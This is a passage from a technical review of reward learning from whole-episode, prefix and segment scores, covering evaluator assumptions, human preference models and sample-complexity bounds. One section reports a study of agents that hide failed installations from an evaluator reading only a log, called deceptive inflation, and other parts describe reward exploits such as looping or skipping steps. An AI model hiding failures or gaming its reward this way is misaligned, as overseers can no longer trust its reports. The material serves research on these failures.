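| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Wan and colleagues, UI-TARS 7B | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Wan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 | 31.9 |

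Separate rewards helped a lot in two of the seven cases, made little difference in four and did harm in one. The largest gain came with the oldest and weakest model. With the two newer models in the same study, separate rewards still raised the reward model's scores, but GPT-4's evaluations showed almost no net improvement in the answers.

Qiu and colleagues' results also show how easily the benefit of a better reward model can be confused with the benefit of giving a separate reward for each sentence. Their sentence-level method beat an ordinary reward model on both language models. On the smaller one, it did just as well when the agent received only the combined score at the end, so the improvement came from a better reward model. Only the larger model gained from the separate rewards, which also made its score rise faster during training.

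Extra information has a better record, but it still needs to be combined with a good overall score. In a study of video conversations, Lee and colleagues used randomized return decomposition to split human ratings of whole sessions into step-by-step rewards. They tested their trained versions of Llama 2 on a second collection of dialogues. Raters would have used the original model again after 66 per cent of its responses. This fell to 30 per cent with rewards from the session ratings alone and 51 per cent with rewards from facial expressions alone, but rose to 70 per cent with both. The expressions helped identify which parts of a highly rated conversation had gone well.

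The choice depends on what the developer knows about the steps. When the developer has only whole-episode scores and the answers are fairly short, a single reward with a good baseline is a strong default, and a temporally coherent reward model can supply the baseline with little compute. Separate rewards for each step are more promising when the developer has reliable information about the steps, such as a worked solution or enough fresh runs. If the step labels are noisy, as SeekJudge's are, it is safer to add their average to the whole-episode score.

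In theory, step-by-step rewards should help most on long agent runs, because a single late score gets noisier as the number of steps grows. The evidence doesn't yet confirm this, because most of the tests above used single answers, and the one controlled comparison on agents combined unreliable step scores with a rule that left out later consequences.

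## What must be true of the evaluator?

Every loss described so far rests on assumptions about how the evaluator arrives at a score. When one of them fails, the regression still settles on an answer, but the answer is no longer the evaluator's own step rewards. There are five main assumptions:

| Assumption | What the evaluator must do | Which scores need it |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Give a step the same credit whatever came before it | All |
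| No anticipation | Score unfinished work for what it has achieved, not for its prospects | Prefixes and clips |
| Full sight | See everything that affects how good the episode was | All |
| Prompt reaction | Respond to the current step, not to one that has passed | Live feedback |
| A stable scale | Mean the same thing by a score at every cut point and on every date | All |

### When one failure spoils the whole episode

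Suppose an evaluator gives an episode 1 point if all four of its steps succeed and 0 otherwise. This evaluator is not additive, because a failure at step 4 lowers the score by 1 if the first three steps succeeded but doesn't change it if an earlier step failed. In the training data, each step fails half the time, independently of the others. The evaluator scores prefixes by the same rule, and the reward model sees only the current step.

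A failure at step 1 always loses the point. Half of the episodes have already failed before step 2, so a failure there loses half a point on average. The same reasoning gives an average loss of 1/4 at step 3 and 1/8 at step 4. A regression on neighbouring prefix scores learns these averages, whereas a regression on whole scores learns 1/8 for every step, because a failure changes the final result only when the other three steps succeed.

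| How costly is a failure? | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from neighbouring prefix scores | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Learned from whole scores | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| True cost if the other steps succeed 99% of the time | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The learned penalties are right for the unreliable agent that produced the data but wrong for the reliable agent the developer wants. Suppose an agent fails step 1 in 10 per cent of episodes and never fails a later step. A shortcut would ensure that step 1 succeeds but make step 4 fail 40 per cent of the time, lowering the pass rate from 90 to 60 per cent. Under the penalties learned from prefix scores, the shortcut gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and loses 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05, so the agent should take it. The penalties learned from whole scores lead to the right choice here, but they are about eight times too small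 relative to any other reward, such as a penalty for slowness.

More episodes from the same agent don't help. Episodes from a better agent do: if each step succeeds with probability q, the costs learned from prefix scores are 1, q, q² and q³, which all approach 1 as q does. A more direct remedy is to tell the reward model whether anything has failed yet. With that one extra fact it can charge a full point for the first failure and nothing for later ones, which fits every prefix score exactly. (Learning from the final pass or fail alone has a further difficulty, a need for data that can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which the next section covers.)

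### Reward models with a memory

Usually nobody knows in advance which facts about the past will matter to the reward. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) train a model to learn them. They assume that the evaluator carries a hidden state h through the episode, updates it at every step, and gives each step a reward r(s, a, h). The hidden state might be a fact about the world, such as whether the agent holds a key, or about the evaluator, such as a mood. The model learns the state updates and the rewards together from whole-episode scores, using the usual squared error.

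They compared four networks. The first takes only the current step as input. The second uses an LSTM to predict the episode's total reward, and its step rewards are the changes in that prediction, much as in RUDDER. The third uses the LSTM's memory to output a reward at every step and adds these rewards up. The fourth does the same but also passes the current step directly to the part that outputs the reward, so the memory only has to hold information about earlier steps.

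Four of the five tasks take place on a flat map, where the agent's recorded state is only its position. It earns reward in a treasure zone under conditions that its position doesn't reveal:

- In Timer, the treasure costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step after that.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone.
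- In Charger, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth is a version of the Lunar Lander game in which the craft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The Key task shows how fitting the totals differs from finding the right step rewards. The figures are mean squared errors over ten repeats:

| Network | Error on totals | Error on step rewards |
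|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, changes in predicted total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, reward at each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, reward at each step, plus direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second network predicted the totals best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network with no memory. Training had used only the total, not its step rewards.

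Early and colleagues then trained agents on both the learned rewards and the learned hidden state. Agents that received the true rewards but not the hidden state did poorly, because they could not tell whether they already had the key. The fourth network produced the best agents overall. In Lunar Lander, only its agents reliably learned to hover, and in that task and Timer they beat agents with the true rewards and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned versions were easier to learn from. The network also still worked well with bad labels. In nearly every comparison, it did better than the memoryless network trained on clean scores until the researchers swapped at least 30 per cent of its scores between episodes.

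However, programs supplied all the scores, and the researchers gave the LSTM exactly two numbers for the hidden state because they knew two were enough. Human evaluators may be harder to model. The peak-end rule from psychology is one reason to expect that a model of human evaluators needs a hidden state. Under this rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Early and colleagues mention the rule but do not test it.

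An evaluator that averages the value of the best step so far and the value of the latest one would produce misleading step rewards. For the coding agent, whose steps are worth 1, 5, 0 and 2, the prefix scores would be 1, 5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the differences would be 1, 4, −2.5 and 1. The tests, which are the third step, would get −2.5 only because they followed the best step. If the agent skipped them, its rewards would add up to 6, but the evaluator would still give it 3.5. A hidden state that held the best and latest values would remove the error.

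### Scores that look ahead

Asked to score half-finished work, an evaluator may find it hard to ignore how things are likely to turn out. Suppose it adds to the points earned so far the points V(s) that it expects from the current state onwards. The difference between neighbouring prefix scores is then

rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the true step reward plus the change in expectations. This is potential-based shaping with V as Φ, so over complete episodes it leaves the best policies unchanged, as long as the evaluator expects nothing more from finished work. The expectations don't even have to be correct. An evaluator with foolish hopes for a certain kind of patch takes the credit back when the hopes fail, provided that someone scores the end of the episode.

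If nobody scores the work when an episode ends, the agent can be rewarded for a step it never took. For example, after a coding agent writes a good patch, an evaluator might score the work at 8 because it assumes the agent will also write a summary, although the work so far has earned only 6. If training episodes can stop there without another score, the agent keeps the 8 and has no reason to write the summary. Scoring the work again at the end would give 6, and the difference of −2 would correct the mistake.

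Anticipation also does harm when people judge separate clips instead of prefixes of one episode. The score for a clip then includes the prospects at its end, but nothing subtracts the prospects at its start. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give a small example in which two actions are available in the same state:

| Action in the clip | True reward | Expected future reward after the clip | Sum |
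|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Someone who looks ahead will prefer the first clip. A model that attributes this preference to rewards inside the clips will wrongly assign the first action a higher reward. Other clips might show the second action followed by good prospects, so the learned reward depends on which clips people happened to see. An agent trained on it may also receive the value of a good position once for every step that usually leads there.

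### Three models of how people judge a clip

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with comparisons between two clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs a number for each clip. There are three proposals for that number:

| Model | Number assigned to a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | The sum of the rewards in the clip |
| Regret | Minus the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over its steps |
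| Bootstrapped return | The sum of the rewards, plus V at the clip's last state |

V\* and Q\* are the values under the best possible policy, so regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. V in the last row is what the person believes about the future, which may be wrong. The methods covered so far mostly assume partial return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is the only penalty in either clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

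They tested the models on people recruited online, who first learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move had a small cost. After the researchers had removed participants who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The table gives each model's average prediction loss on choices that it was not fitted to, and the typical probability (a geometric mean) that this implies for the choice the person actually made:

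| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model clearly predicts people's choices better than the partial-return model, but neither comes close to predicting individual choices. A separate check also favored regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few choices to learn from. With about 180 choices or more, both models always did well enough. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to improve the partial-return model, and without that batch it produced policies worse than random moves.

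The regret model also has a weakness, as Marklund and Van Roy point out, because it assumes that people know how the world works. Someone who wrongly believes that walking off the left edge of a map leads to the right edge, where the treasure is, will approve of steps to the left. A learner that knows the map and assumes the person does too can explain this approval only by wrongly inferring a large reward at the left edge. With the bootstrapped return model, the learner can instead infer that the person wants the treasure and overestimates the value of being at the left edge.

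The remedy is to fit the step rewards r and the expectations V together, then train the agent on r alone. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial evaluators shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid's edges joined up. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning was even slower when the expectations were large. Comparing only clips that end in the same state speeds it up, because the expectations are then equal and cancel. Subtracting the scores of two clips that end in the same state would cancel the expectations in the same way.

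Fitting V isn't enough if people judge by regret and hold false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy themselves show that none of the three models recovers people's goals in that case. The choice between partial return and regret makes no difference if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and actions have predictable results. Whole episodes of one task are therefore safer to judge than clips, even though they reveal less about single steps.

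### Changing the question

Developers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to work it out, or reworded the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

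Showing people the numbers and training them both had clear effects in the intended direction. Rewording had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. When people trained in one game and then judged another, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not, probably because working out regret is tiring. Even so, untrained people in the new game followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. People seem to lean towards judging decisions, and it takes effort to get them to add up rewards instead.

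In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to expected results, but it moved people significantly towards regret. A later section discusses whether an evaluator should judge a decision by its quality or by how it turned out. The training and rewording experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, so they are better evidence that wording matters than a guide to which words to use. For prefix scores, a sensible starting point would be to ask how much of the task the agent has completed, not how well it is going.

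### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the developer fits a sum of step rewards to their judgements, the model learns the advantage under the best policy. This advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), the same researchers studied how much harm results from treating this advantage as a reward.

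With a perfect fit, the best policies stay the same, because the best total from any state is 0 and an agent gets it only by taking the best action every time. Learning is also faster, because each reward already reflects later consequences.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step reward, because the constant changes both totals equally. Because of this and the errors in any real fit, the best actions may score slightly above or below 0. If an agent can gain reward by going round in a loop, it will never finish the task. If every loop loses reward, the agent has an incentive to finish even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 training runs on small grids, an agent trained with the learned function as its reward performed differently from one that simply took the action the function rated highest. The sign of the best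 loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of those runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

Developers can partly fix this by letting clips run past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way. Developers could instead subtract the best action's score in each state, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change which policies are best if people were adding up rewards after all.

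Scores determine the constant, since adding c to every step reward changes the total for g steps by c × g, but its value depends on where the evaluator puts zero. If an evaluator rates each decision out of 10 and gives sound ones a 7, adding up the ratings gives an agent 7 points for every extra sound step, which rewards it for taking longer. For a sum to make sense, a sound step that achieves nothing must score 0.

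This problem has mostly not affected language models. Their training usually treats a whole answer as one action and doesn't add rewards across turns of a conversation, so the highest-scoring answer is the best one under either interpretation. Knox and colleagues warn that the difference between the interpretations will matter once developers do add rewards across turns.

### What the evaluator cannot see

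An evaluator can score only what it observes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse evaluators who see part of an episode, form beliefs about the rest and judge the episode by its expected value under those beliefs. They show that fitting a reward model to such judgements recovers

G_obs(τ) = the average of G over the episodes that the evaluator thinks possible, given what it saw of τ

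where G is the evaluator's true score for an episode it sees in full. Their analysis concerns comparisons, but a squared-error regression on scores would converge to the same function. Two episodes that look alike get the same learned score, however different they are.

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a software package that needs it. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can use an ordinary command, which records success or failure, or one that hides error messages. If a hidden installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver. A visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping, and a hidden failure is worse still; suppose it is 6 points worse. The learned score for the ambiguous log then depends on how suspicious the evaluator is:

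| After installing the driver, the agent | True score | Learned score, 20% suspicion | Learned score, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Fails visibly | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides it | −6 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

At 20 per cent suspicion, hiding a failure appears to raise the score by 3.8 points when it actually lowers it by 1. At 90 per cent, hiding no longer appears to help, but stopping looks worse than a visible failure, so the reward model scores attempting the installation above stopping even when failure is so likely that the agent should not try. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up true reward to make a good impression. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, any policy that is best by the learned score but not by the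 true one must show at least one of these problems.

One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the regression. Each score then gives an equation for an average over several possible episodes. Additivity helps to solve these equations because the same states also appear in episodes that the evaluator saw clearly. In a second example, about a package that installs silently, this method fully recovers the true scores, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors.

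In the driver example, it isn't enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error. The scores therefore determine only an average of the two commands' rewards. A model could fit the scores perfectly while giving the hiding command a large reward and the honest command a correspondingly small one. How to find out what a human evaluator believes is also an open question. Where possible, it is simpler to show the evaluator more, for example by having a separate program record every error.

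### Reactions that arrive late

People who give feedback while they watch respond to something that has already happened. If the delay is d steps and the developer ignores it, the regression gives each step the average reward of whatever usually came d steps earlier. If a robot always straightens up d steps after a good jump, the regression assigns the jump's reward to straightening up.

TAMER, a method from 2008 that fits a reward model to a trainer's live feedback, deals with this by dividing each signal among the recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. COACH, a later method, assumes a fixed delay, which its designers set to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to Minecraft, where an agent learned from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes. A delay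 of one step, just over a second, worked for the trainers in that study. The right delay therefore depends on the task and the trainers.

COACH also spreads each signal back over earlier steps, using an eligibility trace. The action taken k steps before the judged one gets weight λᵏ, where λ is below 1. This lets a trainer judge a whole sequence of actions with one signal, but it gives more credit to later steps whether or not they mattered more.

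Longer gaps between cut points reduce the error from late scores. If every score arrives d steps late, the difference between two scores covers the right number of steps but starts d steps too early. With a delay of 6 steps, 60 per cent of a 10-step difference belongs to the wrong steps, but only 2 per cent of a 300-step difference does. Pausing the recording at each cut point until the evaluator gives a score avoids the delay.

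### Scales that move

The last assumption is that a score means the same thing every time. This could easily fail if the evaluator judges unfinished and finished work differently. Suppose a strict evaluator gives every unfinished prefix of the coding agent's episode half the points it deserves but scores the finished episode correctly. The prefix scores of 1, 6, 6 and 8 become 0.5, 3, 3 and 8, and the step rewards become 0.5, 2.5, 0 and 5. The rewards still add up to 8, so checking the total would not reveal the error, yet the summary earns twice as much as the patch. If a lenient evaluator instead adds a point to every unfinished episode, the first step gains a point and the last one loses a point, which gives the agent a reason to put off finishing. A developer could detect either habit by mixing some finished episodes in with the prefixes without telling the evaluator, and comparing their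 scores with those the same episodes receive when the evaluator knows they are complete.

Feedback also changes as the agent improves. Arumugam and colleagues describe earlier studies in which trainers praised good behaviour less often once the agent did it consistently. COACH's designers concluded that people judge an action relative to what the agent normally does, so human feedback resembles an advantage under the current policy.

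A fixed reward model fitted to feedback from different stages mixes these standards. Suppose a good patch is worth 5 points more than a failed one, and the trainer scores each patch relative to the agent's current average. When half of the patches are good, a good one scores +2.5 and a failed one −2.5. When 90 per cent are good, the scores are +0.5 and −4.5. With equal numbers of patches from the two stages, the regression gives good patches an average of about +1.2 and failed ones −2.8, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 4. Adding a separate constant for each stage to the regression restores the 5-point gap. COACH avoids this problem by using each signal once, to update the policy directly, instead of storing it as a permanent reward.

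People may also score differently if they know what the scores are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system and wanted to teach it certain norms.

A slow drift in the evaluator's generosity over months would affect whole-episode scores more than differences between prefix scores, because general generosity cancels in the differences. If the agent began to write longer summaries while the evaluator grew more generous, the regression would attribute the increase in scores to the summaries. The developer could detect the drift and subtract it by having the evaluator rescore a fixed set of old episodes from time to time.

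## How many scores are needed, and when can no method succeed?

Even if an evaluator meets all of these assumptions, the developer still has to pay for the scores, so it matters how many are enough. The sample complexity of a method is the number of scored episodes it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best. Theorists write H for the number of steps in an episode, which was T in earlier formulas. Their results usually leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for showing how the sample complexity grows than for predicting an actual number of episodes.

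### When the agent collects its own episodes

Efroni and colleagues let the agent choose a new policy before every episode. They measure its regret, the total score it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. If regret grows like c√K, the average loss per episode is c/√K, so reaching an average loss of ε takes about (c/ε)² episodes.

Their agent estimates the step rewards by least squares on visit counts. It adds a bonus to a policy's estimated score when past episodes leave that estimate uncertain, then follows the policy with the highest total. Either that policy is as good as its total suggests, or the score from following it removes some of the uncertainty that earned it the bonus. The proof shows that the amount of uncertainty to remove is limited.

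With S states, A actions, step rewards between 0 and 1 and a known environment, the regret is about SAH√K. When the agent sees every step reward, the best achievable regret is about H√(SAK), even if it has to learn how the environment works. By these bounds, learning from whole-episode scores takes about SA times as many episodes. For a 30-step task with 20 states and 5 actions, reducing the average loss to 3 points would take about a million episodes instead of 10,000. Finding the optimistic policy is also computationally hard in general. A practical version adds random noise to the estimated rewards instead of a bonus, but its regret bound is √(SA) times as large.

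Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar result for their pass-or-fail evaluator. The chance of a pass is a logistic function of a weighted sum of known features of the episode, and the agent has to learn the weights. Regret still grows with √K, but the bound also has a factor of √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point within the range of possible weighted sums. Where the curve is flat, the evaluator passes or fails almost every episode, so the agent learns very little from one more verdict. If the weighted sum can range from −10 to 10, κ is about 22,000.

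### When the episodes already exist

Often the developer has a fixed collection of scored episodes and cannot gather more. Success then depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions a good policy would visit. The usual measure is the coverage coefficient, C. For each action in each state at each step, it divides how often the new policy takes that action by how often the data policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If C is 2, the new policy takes no action in any state at any step more than twice as often as the data policy did.

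The same ratio computed over whole episodes is usually too large to be useful. Suppose a task has one state per step and two actions, and the data policy picks between them at random. A policy that always picks the first action takes it twice as often as the data policy does, so C is 2. But the data policy produces that complete episode only once in 2^H attempts on average, so the whole-episode ratio is 2^H, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and about a billion for 30.

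A whole-episode score would seem to need the second kind of coverage, because the regression checks only whole totals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the first kind is enough. They assume that the evaluator is additive, that whole scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the true step rewards are among the candidates the regression can choose from. If R is the number of candidates and N the number of episodes, the error in the predicted average score of any new policy is then at most about

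H^(3/2) · √(C · log(R) / N)

Outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. Process supervision also needs at least about C/ε² episodes in the worst case.

The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A reward model that overrates the patch by 5 points and underrates the summary by 5 fits the totals perfectly, but a new policy might combine the overrated patch with an ending that doesn't cancel the error. Jia and colleagues rule this out with their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. If the data policy often reaches a state mid-episode by two different routes and continues from it in two different ways, the data contain all four combinations, because what happens after the state does not depend on the route. If the total error is nearly zero in all four, both routes must have nearly the same error, and both continuations must have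 nearly the opposite error. A new policy that recombines these pieces therefore also has a total error near zero. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often as the data policy does.

This is why the earlier example of good patches and long summaries doesn't contradict the theorem. If the state shows whether the patch is good, the data never contain a long summary after a failed patch. Coverage is then infinitely bad for any policy that writes one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy.

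Jia and colleagues apply the result by fitting step rewards on half of the episodes, using them to label the other half, and then running any method that expects step rewards. This requires good coverage of every policy the method might choose. A pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, requires good coverage only of the best policy.

For language models, the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is all the text so far, the two kinds of coverage become the same, because only one route leads to each state. Suppose a new policy always writes the same 1,000-token answer, and the data policy gave each token a probability of 90 per cent. C is then more than 10⁴⁵. Training may still work because a network gives similar outputs for similar texts, but the theorem doesn't account for that.

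### The exact price of having one score

"Up to powers of H" could hide a large cost. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked it out for step rewards between 0 and 1, so that whole scores run from 0 to H. Their pessimistic algorithm needs about C · H⁴/ε² episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms. With a reward for every step, the known lower limit is H³/ε². (These powers are not comparable with the one in Jia and colleagues' bound, which uses a different scale for the scores.)

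Their hard case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the environment. Rough arithmetic shows where the H⁴ comes from. To lose less than ε over H steps, the agent must detect differences of about ε/H at a single step. Ren and Xie allow a score to be anything between 0 and H as long as it is right on average, so a single score can easily be off by order H. Averaging over N episodes reduces this error to about H/√N, which falls to ε/H when N is about H⁴/ε².

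The same arithmetic for other kinds of noise suggests that the evaluator's consistency matters more than the number of steps:

| Feedback on the chain | Episodes needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Whole scores with errors as large as H | H⁴/ε² |
| Whole scores that add up independent errors from each step | H³/ε² |
| A separate reward for each step, with an error of about 1 | H²/ε² |
| Whole scores with no error | H + 1 |

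In the last row, each score gives an exact equation, and 31 well-chosen episodes would be enough to solve a 30-step chain. So the general limit of H³/ε² for step rewards must come from problems with difficulties the chain lacks.

Ren and Xie also extend their result to comparisons of two whole episodes and find the same dependence on H "up to preference-model constants". Those constants can be enormous because they contain the inverse slope of the logistic curve over the full range of possible scores, and this inverse slope grows exponentially with the range.

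### When every step must succeed

The most striking result in their paper concerns the all-or-nothing evaluator from the previous section, who gives 1 point only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that an agent learning from N such episodes can lose, on average, at least

¼ · (1 − N · 2^(1−H))

of the single point available. Getting the loss below 1/8 therefore takes at least 2^(H−2) episodes, even with no chance in the environment and a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

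The problem is like opening a combination lock. Suppose one of two actions is right at each step, and an episode scores 0 unless every action is right. If the data policy picks actions at random, nearly every episode scores 0, and from a 0 we can learn only that at least one action was wrong.

| Feedback | Growth | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for every step | H³ | 1,000 | 27,000 |
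| One additive score | H⁴ | 10,000 | 810,000 |
| One point if every step succeeds | 2^(H−2) | 256 | 268,435,456 |

The first two rows are for a loss of 1 point and leave out C and constants, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful. If the developer accepts a loss of 10 per cent of the maximum score instead, the additive row becomes 10,000 and 90,000. The lock needs a manageable number of scores at 10 steps, but at 30 steps it needs more than almost any human evaluator could give.

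Chatterji and colleagues' result for pass-or-fail scores doesn't avoid this problem. A logistic curve can approximate the all-or-nothing rule only if its weights grow with the number of steps, and κ then grows exponentially.

Scoring prefixes by the same rule would not solve the problem for a fixed data set of random guesses either. A prefix score shows whether the 30th action was right only if the first 29 were, which happens about once in 537 million episodes. But with prefix scores, an agent that can collect new data would open the 30-step lock in at most 31 episodes. Each failure would show where the first wrong action was, and since each step has only two actions, the agent would then know the right one.

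Better data help as well. Ren and Xie define a coefficient that is large when very different step rewards produce nearly the same final scores. For the 30-step lock, it is at least 537 million if each step in the data succeeds half the time. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a difference at a single step shrinks by a factor of only about 1.3 in the final score. They prove that learning takes a manageable number of episodes when this coefficient and a related one are small. Their proof requires that the developer knows the rule that combines the steps, and that the rule can be computed backwards from the last step.

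### Any policy's advantage can serve as the step reward

The results so far concern recovering the evaluator's own step rewards. Jia and colleagues also show that a developer can instead reward each step by its advantage under any policy μ, good or bad. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards also maximises the original score.

The proof rests on an identity from 2002, the performance difference lemma:

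expected score of π − expected score of μ = expected sum of μ's advantages over π's episodes

An advantage is, on average, the step's reward plus the change in μ's expected future score, so this is potential-based shaping with μ's value function as Φ. The identity also explains why an agent that added up all later rewards chose correctly in the earlier example of the small fix and the rewrite, even though the predictor was out of date.

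With estimated advantages, the loss is at most about 2H times the square root of the mean squared error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient covers every possible policy, since training could produce any of them.

Using Q as the step reward doesn't work, because Q counts all the points still to come and the agent can receive the same points more than once. For example, if one route earns 10 points and then 0, and another earns 0 and then 8, the agent receives 10 + 0 = 10 on the first route and 8 + 8 = 16 on the second, so it picks the worse route. Advantages favour the better route. If μ chooses each route half the time, the first-step advantages are +1 for the first route and −1 for the second, and the second-step advantages are zero. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising Q can lose at least a third of the whole score range, and they warn that the practice is common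 in training language models.

### Exploring with only final scores

Jia and colleagues' main theorem requires data that already cover good behaviour. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent can find such data by itself. Their answer depends on coverability, the smallest coefficient that a single data distribution could achieve for all policies at once. On the chain it is 2, because random choices cover every policy equally well. The agent does not need to know this ideal distribution.

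With whole scores between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes, where C_cov is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards. The algorithm chooses the step rewards and value estimates together, favouring optimistic ones that still fit the scores. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail, as the next section explains.

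The data collection resembles a cut point. For each new policy it tries, the agent runs H episodes. The first follows the new policy for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy, the second switches after two steps, and so on. Neighbouring episodes follow the same rules except at one step, so the difference between their expected scores is the average advantage of the new policy's action at that step, measured against the reference policy. The cut divides the agent's behaviour, and the evaluator still scores only finished episodes.

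If the environment is deterministic, the agent needs only one episode per policy. The true reward for a step then equals the step's optimal Q-value minus the optimal value of the next state. The algorithm fits a value function so that these differences add up to the episode's score, without a separate reward model. The bound on the number of episodes rises to H⁴/ε², but the proof needs fewer assumptions.

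Chen and colleagues also found a family of two-step problems in which learning from only the total reward takes far more episodes than learning from each step's reward. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers, and the agent knows how the environment works. It needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the two rewards separately, but a number that grows exponentially with d if it sees only their sum. Learning from the sum is as hard as a known problem in which an action earns nothing unless it points close to an unknown direction, and in many dimensions almost no guess does. This is compatible with their positive result only because coverability in these problems is exponentially large. An additive evaluator and a short episode therefore don't guarantee that an agent can learn from a practical number of episodes.

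### What more segments buy

Segment feedback falls between one score per episode and one per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and show that how regret changes with m depends on what kind of score each segment gets.

Under binary feedback, the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or down, and the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. The agent still tries to maximise the total reward, not the number of thumbs up. If step rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, the regret bound contains the factor

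exp(H · r_max / (2m))

and a lower bound shows that some such factor is unavoidable. The reason is the flat part of the logistic curve again. A long segment with a large total gets a thumbs up almost regardless of any single action. For 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, the factor falls quickly:

| Segments | Steps in each | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 |
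| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. The lower bound also contains √m, so it is smallest when m is roughly H · r_max, which is 50 segments in this example.

Under sum feedback, the evaluator gives a noisy total of the rewards in each segment. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of about SA√(HK) on the regret and a lower bound of about √(SAHK). Apart from logarithmic factors, neither depends on the number of segments, m. More segments provide more observations, but each one covers fewer steps and so gives less information about the episode's total, and the two effects cancel. For whole-episode scores, the upper bound improves on Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of √H.

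Their simulations match both results. As the number of segments grew, regret fell steeply under binary feedback (9 states, 5 actions, 30,000 episodes) but barely changed under sum feedback (3 states, 5 actions, 1,000 episodes).

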